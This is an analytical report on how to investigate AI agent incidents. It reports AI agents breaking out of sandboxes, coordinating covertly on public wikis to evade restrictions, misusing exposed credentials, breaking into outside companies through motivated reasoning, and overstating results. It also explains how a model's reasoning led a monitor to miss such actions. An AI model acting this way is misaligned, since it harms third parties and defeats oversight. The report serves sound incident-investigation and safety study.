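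The blog post fills part of this gap by quoting messages and short pieces of reasoning. The quotations are useful, and some are unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI chose them, shortened some and left out the surrounding text, so a reader can't tell how typical they are. METR and Redwood Research saw about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) has questioned whether OpenAI limited the two groups' review.

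The most important omission Forlini identified is the prompt. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard instructions or change them, and OpenAI did not publish the instructions it used or answer her question about them. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had argued that the model was simply doing what it was asked. The prompt would help test this claim by showing whether the instructions limited where agents could look for an answer.

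The best public evidence on this point is a line of reasoning in the blog post, in which one agent wrote that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF" (Hugging Face). The agent had therefore recognised a limit, and it went ahead after another agent told it to. This counts against Stamos's explanation for that agent but provides little evidence about the several hundred others.

### Anthropic's espionage report

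OpenAI's critics could compare its statements with Hugging Face's, but outsiders had almost no way to check the account Anthropic published in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

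Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the attackers' network addresses or file hashes, that security teams can search for in their own logs. A company that found one of the addresses in its records from September 2025 would have evidence of the campaign independent of Anthropic's account. Without indicators, Anthropic was the only source for the number of targets, the link to China and the AI's share of the work.

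Companies can have good reasons to withhold such details. Victims may want to stay anonymous, and publishing the traces would show the attackers how they were detected. Indicators such as network addresses can confirm that an attack took place, but they would not have settled the most striking claim, about how much of the work a model did. To check that, an investigator would need the transcripts and a definition of "work", since the model's shares of the commands, hours and decisions could be very different from one another.

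Anthropic wrote in its report that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. This is more believable than some other parts of the report because it makes Claude look less capable as an attacker, so Anthropic had little reason to make it up. The company also corrected its announcement a day after publishing it and added a dated note describing the change. It had originally written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

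### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times agreed that the December outage had happened but disagreed about its cause. The newspaper reported in February 2026 that the coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which led to the outage. Amazon blamed user error and a role with overly broad permissions.

The newspaper had also reported a second incident. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud service entirely false, but it issued no such denial about Kiro's part in the first outage. Since Amazon denied one claim so bluntly, it would probably have denied the other if it could. This inference from silence is weaker evidence than a log entry, but it fits the newspaper's account.

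Amazon said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone can get access to live systems. Peer review would help against both a careless engineer and an agent that makes a bad choice, so adding it does not show which explanation is correct.

Both sides had interests. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, and blaming a permission setting protects the agent's reputation. The explanation still reflected badly on Amazon, because the user was one of its own engineers and the faulty role was its own. The newspaper relied on unnamed Amazon employees. Four employees are stronger evidence than one, but they count as a single source if they had all read the same internal report.

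### When to believe a company

Fear of legal liability affects what a company writes down as well as what it publishes. Two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Reuters that it was locked down and shaped by company lawyers. The technical report says OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement because it can keep an expert's findings confidential in a later lawsuit. The inquiry can still be honest, but the arrangement means readers have only OpenAI's word for what CrowdStrike confirmed.

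A more ordinary problem is that companies make early statements before they know everything that happened. Oreskovic quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the difficulty of working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the company expects its review to take months. Companies are therefore likely to revise early claims about scale upward. In July OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties about a wider range of misconduct. Nothing has so far contradicted its claim that no other incident was as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

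Companies usually protect their reputations by playing incidents down, but AI companies can also gain by making their models look powerful. In its first statement, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic's estimate that an AI did most of a spy group's work also advertises what the AI can do. Investigators normally give more weight to admissions that hurt the speaker, but admitting that a model was dangerously capable may not hurt the company that made it.

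The most trustworthy parts of a company's account are damaging admissions that outsiders could not have uncovered. The statement "Our staff saw the warning and let the test continue" is clearly one. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered the advice given on 27 June, and publishing it invites lawsuits and regulation. The same applies to OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

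Companies also deserve credit for their access and expertise. OpenAI searched millions of its models' training and test runs for similar behaviour. No outsider could have done this, and few would have known what to look for. Searches of this kind produced some of the most useful figures in the case. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This is good evidence that very hard or impossible tasks drove the misconduct, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent it.

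A company's statement that it found no evidence of something needs more careful reading, because its value depends on how the company searched. OpenAI says it found no sign that any other process ran a file that the agents had planted in its systems. This is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded it. A company can make such a statement useful by saying which logs it searched and for which dates.

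Claims about what would have happened under other conditions are weaker still. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says it used hindsight from this incident to make its monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident it had used to improve them. A fairer test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen and include a count of false alarms.

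## Reconstruction from public traces

When the company running an agent publishes little about an incident, outsiders can sometimes work out what the agent did from the traces it left on other people's websites. Nobody made these records for an inquiry, and the company usually can't alter them.

| Trace | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of a wiki page | What text appeared and when, sometimes with a network address | The site may discard short or old edits |
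| Account creation date | The earliest date the account could have posted | Someone may open an account long before using it |
| Timestamps of many posts | Speed, pauses and daily rhythm | A person can schedule posts |
| Commit log (a list of saved changes to code) | The content and order of the changes | The author's own computer supplies the date |
| Archived page | What the page contained when someone captured it | It shows nothing about the time between captures |
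| Writing habits | Links between accounts that share odd names or phrases | Agents and people copy one another |

Investigators save the traces, put them in order, and group those that probably share an author. They then test other explanations and ask the suspected author or company for a reply.

### A message board on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They reported that AI agents had filled DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, with thousands of messages to one another. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

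The agents were looking up facts on the web in timed tasks, usually of five questions. They were supposed to have read-only access to websites, but they found a way to write to them. In one task, the agents had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then had to wait more than 43 minutes for the next question, which they couldn't see in advance. An agent that had already reached a later question could therefore save the others a lot of work, and the agents used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

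After the break-in at Hugging Face, researchers looked for agents communicating through public websites. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). This approach found one message board efficiently, but because it started from a guess about where agents would go, it can't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

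### Preserving and dating the edits

The Berkeley Protocol advises saving pages first, which was especially important here because a moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. The researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and put a copy on their own site. Some pages are lost because DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters. Willison then turned the published data into a searchable database, which created another copy that the researchers did not control.

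The researchers removed personal information from their copy and left out ordinary human edits. This protects the wiki's users, but readers of the copy can't check whether the researchers correctly distinguished agents from people. To check, they would have to go back to the wiki, which publicly logs every visitor's network address.

DseWiki's server dates each edit, so the chronology doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. The agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and first wrote to DseWiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, except for a short burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

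Some messages also contain a time, which investigators can use to check the server's clock. On 19 June one agent warned that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order "as of external 14:04 UTC". If the clock is right, the server should date that message to shortly after 14:04.

Anyone who relies on summaries can get the date badly wrong. The OECD's automated incident monitor has two entries on the case. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the incident began in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) says spring 2024.

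### Grouping the edits

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the messages carried 3,700 different names, which the agents chose themselves. The number of names doesn't establish the number of agents, because an agent could use several names or share one with other agents. The researchers grouped the edits by other signs, including superhuman speed and an intense focus on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests.

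Published totals of agent edits and posts differ mainly because they cover different things. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined. Ars Technica attributed all 18,000 to DseWiki. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office rounded the figure up to "nearly 20,000".

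Ars Technica also described the activity as probably part of a test of hacking ability. The researchers had described web look-up tasks, and said they didn't know whether OpenAI was using them for training or testing. The mistake matters because people had explained earlier misconduct by saying that the agents were doing what a hacking test required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki case shows this explanation cannot account for all such misconduct, and he is right if the researchers have identified the task correctly.

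### Who ran the agents

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a link to OpenAI. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose a name and models from other companies have sometimes claimed to come from OpenAI.

The network addresses were more informative. According to eSecurity Planet, 98.5% of the 17,000 suspected DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. A common origin is therefore likely, but Azure has many customers, and the addresses don't show which one was responsible.

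The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes the addresses its web crawlers use, so a site's owner can check whether traffic under a crawler's name really comes from OpenAI. But according to the company's documentation, ChatGPT-User visits pages when users ask questions, so even genuine traffic could have come from any ChatGPT user.

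The best evidence was in the wiki's visitor log. Addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped. On 26 June, 33 such addresses appeared. So many people at one company would probably not have opened an almost abandoned German wiki on the same day unless they knew what was on it.

Investigators have long used IP addresses to link anonymous activity to organisations. In 2007, Willison's *List anonymous wikipedia edits from interesting organizations* pointed readers to a list of anonymous Wikipedia edits from addresses at the CIA and Fox News. Such a match shows that somebody used an organisation's network, but not that the organisation approved of what they did.

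A hoax is unlikely, because its author would have had to post thousands of consistent messages over several weeks on a site that almost nobody read. It is harder to rule out that a customer was running agents on OpenAI's models from Azure, and that OpenAI's staff noticed, looked at the wiki and closed the account. From outside, the visits and the sudden stop would look the same as in an internal test. Names such as "OAIResearchMar26" and the format of the tasks make an internal test more likely, but only OpenAI's confirmation settled the matter.

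The researchers have interests too. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems escape human control. Publishing the data was the right answer to any suspicion of bias, because sceptics can repeat the analysis.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told Reuters that it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it hadn't seen, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for access. Reuters also reported that OpenAI disputed a description of some of the agents' conduct as attempted hacking, "based on its analysis of the material Thursday", the day before publication. These statements conflict only if "the material" was the report. Reuters doesn't specify what it was, and it could have been the public wiki pages or extracts that the reporters had sent.

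OpenAI's other answers are harder to reconcile. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the German activity wasn't related to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. But according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026), a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company learned of them. OpenAI could know that the two episodes were unrelated only if it had its own information about the wiki. The episodes may well be unrelated, since the researchers also thought that a separate group of agents was probably responsible.

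On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The confirmation establishes who ran the agents, but not how many edits they made or what their instructions were.

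Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* notes that journalists normally let a company respond to the main findings of an investigation but don't have to hand over the whole text. Researchers can do the same. They lose little by sending a list of dates and factual questions once they have saved the evidence. In this case, the researchers could have learned from a useful reply whether the tasks were for training or testing. They gave OpenAI a reason not to answer by refusing it access, although this delayed its confirmation by only a day.

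The more serious dispute is about what OpenAI did before September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that legal advisers and others had resisted a wider inquiry into agents' behaviour. OpenAI denied that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison calls this denial quite narrow, since it doesn't cover resistance from other staff or resistance to an inquiry beyond this incident.

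The visitor log suggests the company knew earlier than "weeks" implies. Somebody at OpenAI had probably seen the wiki by 21 June, almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the log can't show who the visitors were, what they understood or whether they told their managers. Staff may have known in June, while senior officials may have found out only in August.

Willison doubted that OpenAI would try to cover up an incident when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. That is a fair point if the company expected people to look. But the messages had been public for more than three months before anyone outside OpenAI reported them, so staying silent could easily have seemed safe.

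Mowshowitz calls the episode a cover-up, mainly because OpenAI's reply to a congressional letter on 31 August didn't mention the wiki although, in his reading, one question clearly asked for it. Representative Casar's office pointed out in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's reply did acknowledge, in a footnote, "earlier training and evaluation activities" from May onwards. Nobody could have found DseWiki from that hint. The omission is well established, but claims about the motive rest on unnamed sources and inference.

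Von Arx went further and wrote that she doubted the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. The public record can't support this. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to the company's own evaluations and decided not to stop them, so an internal warning was not enough to prevent the attack. Public pressure might have prevented it, but there is no way to check.

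### Other sites and what silence means

After the researchers published their data, others used it to guide their own searches. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the sites to any company.

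Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that refers to six sets of independent investigators. If they used the DseWiki data to choose their search terms, their searches were not fully independent, although each new page they found is still separate evidence. Posts dated before 4 September are stronger evidence, because after that anyone could have copied the agents' style.

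Some traces turned up in odd places. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded the requests, which included one user's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data. Investigators who find an exposed key should warn its owner before they publish a link to the records.

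The sudden stop on DseWiki doesn't show that the agents stopped posting altogether. Fortune also describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. The DseWiki agents may have moved there or to sites nobody has found.

An incident can also leave no public traces. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports a June breach that became public only when the prime minister spoke about it in September. Until then, a search of public wikis would not have revealed it.

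A website's owner can see more than outsiders because it also has private logs. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) covers an inquiry by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation listed edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, and said that heavy automated traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation was right to be cautious about who operated the agents and whether the traffic contributed to the outage, because it could see the traffic but not the agents' transcripts.

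The foundation said it focused on agents operated by OpenAI, and the volunteers searched for habits seen in OpenAI's agents. Neither search was likely to identify agents from Anthropic, Google or anyone else, so the lack of similar findings about those companies is weak evidence that their agents behaved better.

### Earlier activity on Hugging Face

Independent investigators have also found that agents were active on Hugging Face from 13 May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives 26 May, 13 days later, as the date agents first used the shared internal service to reach the internet, and describes agents using Hugging Face accounts that day.

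Both dates can be right. OpenAI's date applies to one route to the internet from one set of tests. The agents doing web look-up tasks already had permission to read websites, and some were trying to post by 11 May. Agents seen on Hugging Face two days later may have belonged to that group or to another that OpenAI's report doesn't cover.

Given the earlier date, readers shouldn't treat 26 May as the first time OpenAI's agents acted on outside sites. Casar's office made a similar claim when it wrote that agents "first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26". The main outside inquiry, METR (2026), could not have corrected the date because it focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

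With this finding, the break-in still dates from 11 July, when the agents first entered Hugging Face's live systems. To connect activity in May with that attack, an investigator would need to match Hugging Face's account records with OpenAI's transcripts for the same days.

### Agent or human on Moltbook

The DseWiki messages came too fast for people to have typed them. It is often harder to tell whether a person told an agent what to write. Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, is supposed to be for agents only. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes it as a Reddit-like site where humans can watch. Agents there appeared to found governments and complain about their users, and screenshots spread widely.

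Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* gives two reasons to think much of the activity was real. Comments arrived too quickly for humans to have written them all, and the author's own agent wrote similar ones when he let it join. But he warned that any particularly interesting post might have been a human's idea.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this with posting times. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes its agent at regular intervals. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in to prompt it disturbs the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

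coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account that posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7 hours, so its coefficient of variation is about 0.18. An account that posts at gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a standard deviation of about 5.2 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.3.

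Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. By this classification, about 15% of active accounts were autonomous, 55% were human-influenced, and about 30% fell in between. None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous account. After a 44-hour shutdown of the site that required accounts to reconnect, the human-influenced accounts tended to return first, as one would expect if people were attending to them.

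The method can err in both directions. Events that occur at random have a coefficient of about 1, so an agent that replies whenever somebody mentions it can look human-influenced without any human involvement. An agent can also look human-influenced because its owner closes the laptop it runs on at night. An account that posts regularly may still be following detailed instructions that a person wrote once before leaving it to run. The coefficient is also unreliable for accounts with few posts. Li's shares are therefore best read as estimates of how often people disturbed the agents' schedules, and they can't show who thought of a particular post.

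### What MJ Rathbun's operator said

The same problem arose with MJ Rathbun, the agent that published the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because an agent can carry out a human's plan.

In a later account, which Shambaugh discussed on The Shamblog, the anonymous operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts and little supervision, and the operator usually sent it replies of five to ten words. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it was published. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally.

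The operator also released the file that described the agent's personality, which included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down." If the file is genuine, a person had encouraged the agent to be combative, and the agent may then have chosen the target and written the attack without further direction. Neither "the agent did it" nor "a human did it" would then be an adequate description. The operator couldn't say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, so the agent may have written part of the encouragement itself.

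This account fits the public traces, but so would one in which the operator asked for the attack. The operator had an obvious reason to deny asking for it, and left the agent running for days after the post appeared. As Ezell and colleagues point out, public data leave out an agent's chain of thought, and here they also leave out the operator's messages to the agent. Dated copies of those messages and of the personality file would best test the denial, and the operator is most likely to have them.

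## Searching transcripts and re-running the agent

In 2026, Anthropic searched its transcripts and re-ran its models after Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The results changed the company's explanation of what went wrong.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built them. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

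### Two explanations of the same incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth incident and was more critical of the models.

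| Model | What it did | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Saw that the system was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Reckless, and hardly considered whether it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and got into a security company's database | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Explained away strong evidence that its targets were real |
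| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Stopped when it recognised a real company | Stopping may have been luck |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine | Not yet found | Less worrying than the others, on a preliminary look |

In September, Anthropic named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which is reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, which is continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, so the new explanation supplements the earlier one, a configuration error, rather than replacing it.

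The main experiments concern the first three incidents, so the fourth wasn't the reason for the change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named both faults on 31 August, while the tests were still under way, using the term "motivated reasoning". The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

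The July account already contained reasons for doubt. It quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and said a human would probably have realised the exercise had become real. But Anthropic relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

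### How the first search missed a case

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents by the next day. To work quickly, Anthropic had AI agents look for the relevant material, but they missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

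Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The search could still have missed an incident. The incident's transcript might have been outside the collection, as in July. The initial scan might have found no sign of internet access, or Claude might have read the transcript and misjudged it. Searching more transcripts helps only with the first problem.

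### What "no other cases found" is worth

Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. Even if they had been a random sample of all incidents, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample, since Anthropic knew about them before it ran the wider search.

Checking some of the unflagged transcripts would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose investigators read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing. The highest share of incidents that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p that solves:

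(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

The upper limit on the incident rate is about 3 in 10,000. About 472 million transcripts were unflagged, so up to roughly 140,000 of them could still contain an incident. The true number is probably far smaller, but this check couldn't show that. Investigators would have to read about 140 million transcripts to lower the limit from 140,000 to ten.

A more practical test is to insert invented incidents into ordinary transcripts and count how many the search catches. If it catches all of 100 varied cases, investigators can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of incidents like those. The invented incidents should include some in which the agent insists that nothing is real, because another of Anthropic's experiments suggests reviewers may miss these.

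In that experiment, Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor that it uses to check internal transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can hide an incident. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. A careful search would therefore review each transcript with and without the reasoning.

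Anthropic's result also covers only serious cases that involved the internet. In August it reported that models had used various other configuration errors in its test environments without compromising anything outside them. METR (2026) similarly wrote that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that details would follow. The value of this statement, like that of similar ones from OpenAI, depends on how the search was done.

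### Re-running the model from a saved point

Critics questioned the July explanation before Anthropic revised it. Hua (2026), in *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, doubted that reading the models' reasoning could establish what they believed. He suggested examining the model's internal activity, and inserting a sentence such as "Wait, this looks like the real world" into its reasoning to see whether the attack stopped. Anthropic's September assessment includes both kinds of test.

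To resample, the investigator cuts the transcript just before the action in question, gives the remaining text to the same model and lets it continue. The software picks each word partly at random, so the model may act differently each time. The investigator therefore repeats this many times and counts how often the model takes the action. If the test runs for several turns, someone has to supply the tool outputs, because the model can't be allowed to attack the same company again. Anthropic had another Claude model write these outputs and used a model to grade the results.

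These runs give a baseline rate. The investigator then edits one thing in the transcript and repeats the runs. If the rate changes by more than chance would explain, the edit probably caused the change.

| Model and edit | What Anthropic counted | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: signs added that the system is real | Actions outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7: record added of a long-established business | Any use of the real company's site | 69% | 67% |
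| Opus 4.7: banner added that forbids access | The same | 69% | 23% |
| Internal model: real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stopping within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal model: reasoning made to begin by stating that the target is real | The same | 5.5% | 100% |

The Mythos 5 result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic re-ran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added details such as genuine security certificates to what it had just read. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If it had gone ahead only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, this much doubt should have made it do so less often.

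When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Certainty that the host was real therefore changed the model's behaviour, but a substantial chance of harming real people was not enough to stop it, so its behaviour is better described as reckless than confused.

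Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic's case for biased reasoning rests partly on a less controlled comparison. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, while the model's reasoning in the original run clearly identified the system as real for about 1% of actions. But the copies were asked the question directly and hadn't seen the earlier text, including the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement may explain part of the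 gap. Giving the copies the original prompt would help separate the statement's effect from the model's bias.

Answers to follow-up questions support the same conclusion, though they have the weaknesses of any explanation a model gives of itself. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, even though who reads an answer has no bearing on whether a target is real.

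### Different causes in different models

The edits also show that the incidents didn't all have the same cause. Opus 4.7 already treated its target as a real company, so more evidence that it was real made no difference. A banner forbidding access greatly reduced its use of the site, and a firmer note from the operator ended it. A developer could reduce this problem by clearly stating the limits of an exercise. That might not be enough for Mythos 5, because it soon stopped following a reminder.

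Resampling undermined the most encouraging part of the July account, in which Anthropic credited the internal research model with stopping by itself and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In re-runs from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would have stopped within 100 actions. If the same factors kept a run going throughout, far fewer would have. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

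The same model behaved much better when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. It then always gave up within four turns of finding that its practice target had gone offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped it. The test design therefore contributed more than the open internet connection alone.

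### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also used two tools that read a model's internal activity. One produces a written description of what the activity appears to represent, and the other scores how closely it resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions in its transcript. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

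These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but they are weak evidence. The first tool's output can include made-up claims. It described some answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for going on. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive by themselves, and the resampling results would support much the same diagnosis without them.

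### Rates in a simulated version of the test

Resampling starts from a history in which the agent may already have done harm, and this can make further harm more likely. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise that models could start from the beginning and could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside organisation's system.

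| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

With 150 runs, chance alone makes each rate uncertain. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval for Mythos 5, where p is 0.82, n is 150 and z is 1.96:

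centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.812

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.061

The intervals are about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5, and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than both newer models in this exercise, but the difference between the newer two could easily be chance.

The interval doesn't cover errors in the exercise itself. An AI auditor ran it and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. They also don't measure how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, where impossible hacking tasks are rare.

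### What a re-run can establish

A re-run shows what a model tends to do under given conditions, but investigators need a further step to explain a single event. Opus 4.7 used the real company's site in 69 of every 100 unedited re-runs and in 23 of every 100 with the banner, so the banner would have stopped at least 46 of those 69, or two thirds. If the original run was typical of the re-runs, the lack of a clear prohibition probably made a difference to it, but nobody can show that the banner would have stopped that particular run.

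Resampling also can't explain how a model acquired its tendencies, because every re-run uses the same trained model. To study that, Anthropic compared the released version of Mythos 5 with one that shared the first part of its training but then received more exercises that reward a model for accepting legitimate limits. The version with more exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had dropped early versions of these exercises from the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. Anthropic found no single root cause.

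An investigator also needs the same model. If the developer has retired it, a re-run with its successor shows only how the successor behaves. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of runs and Opus 5 in all of them. In a replay of the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. One replay can therefore mislead investigators about how a model compares with others. In these replays, the models were also continuing actions that another model had begun.

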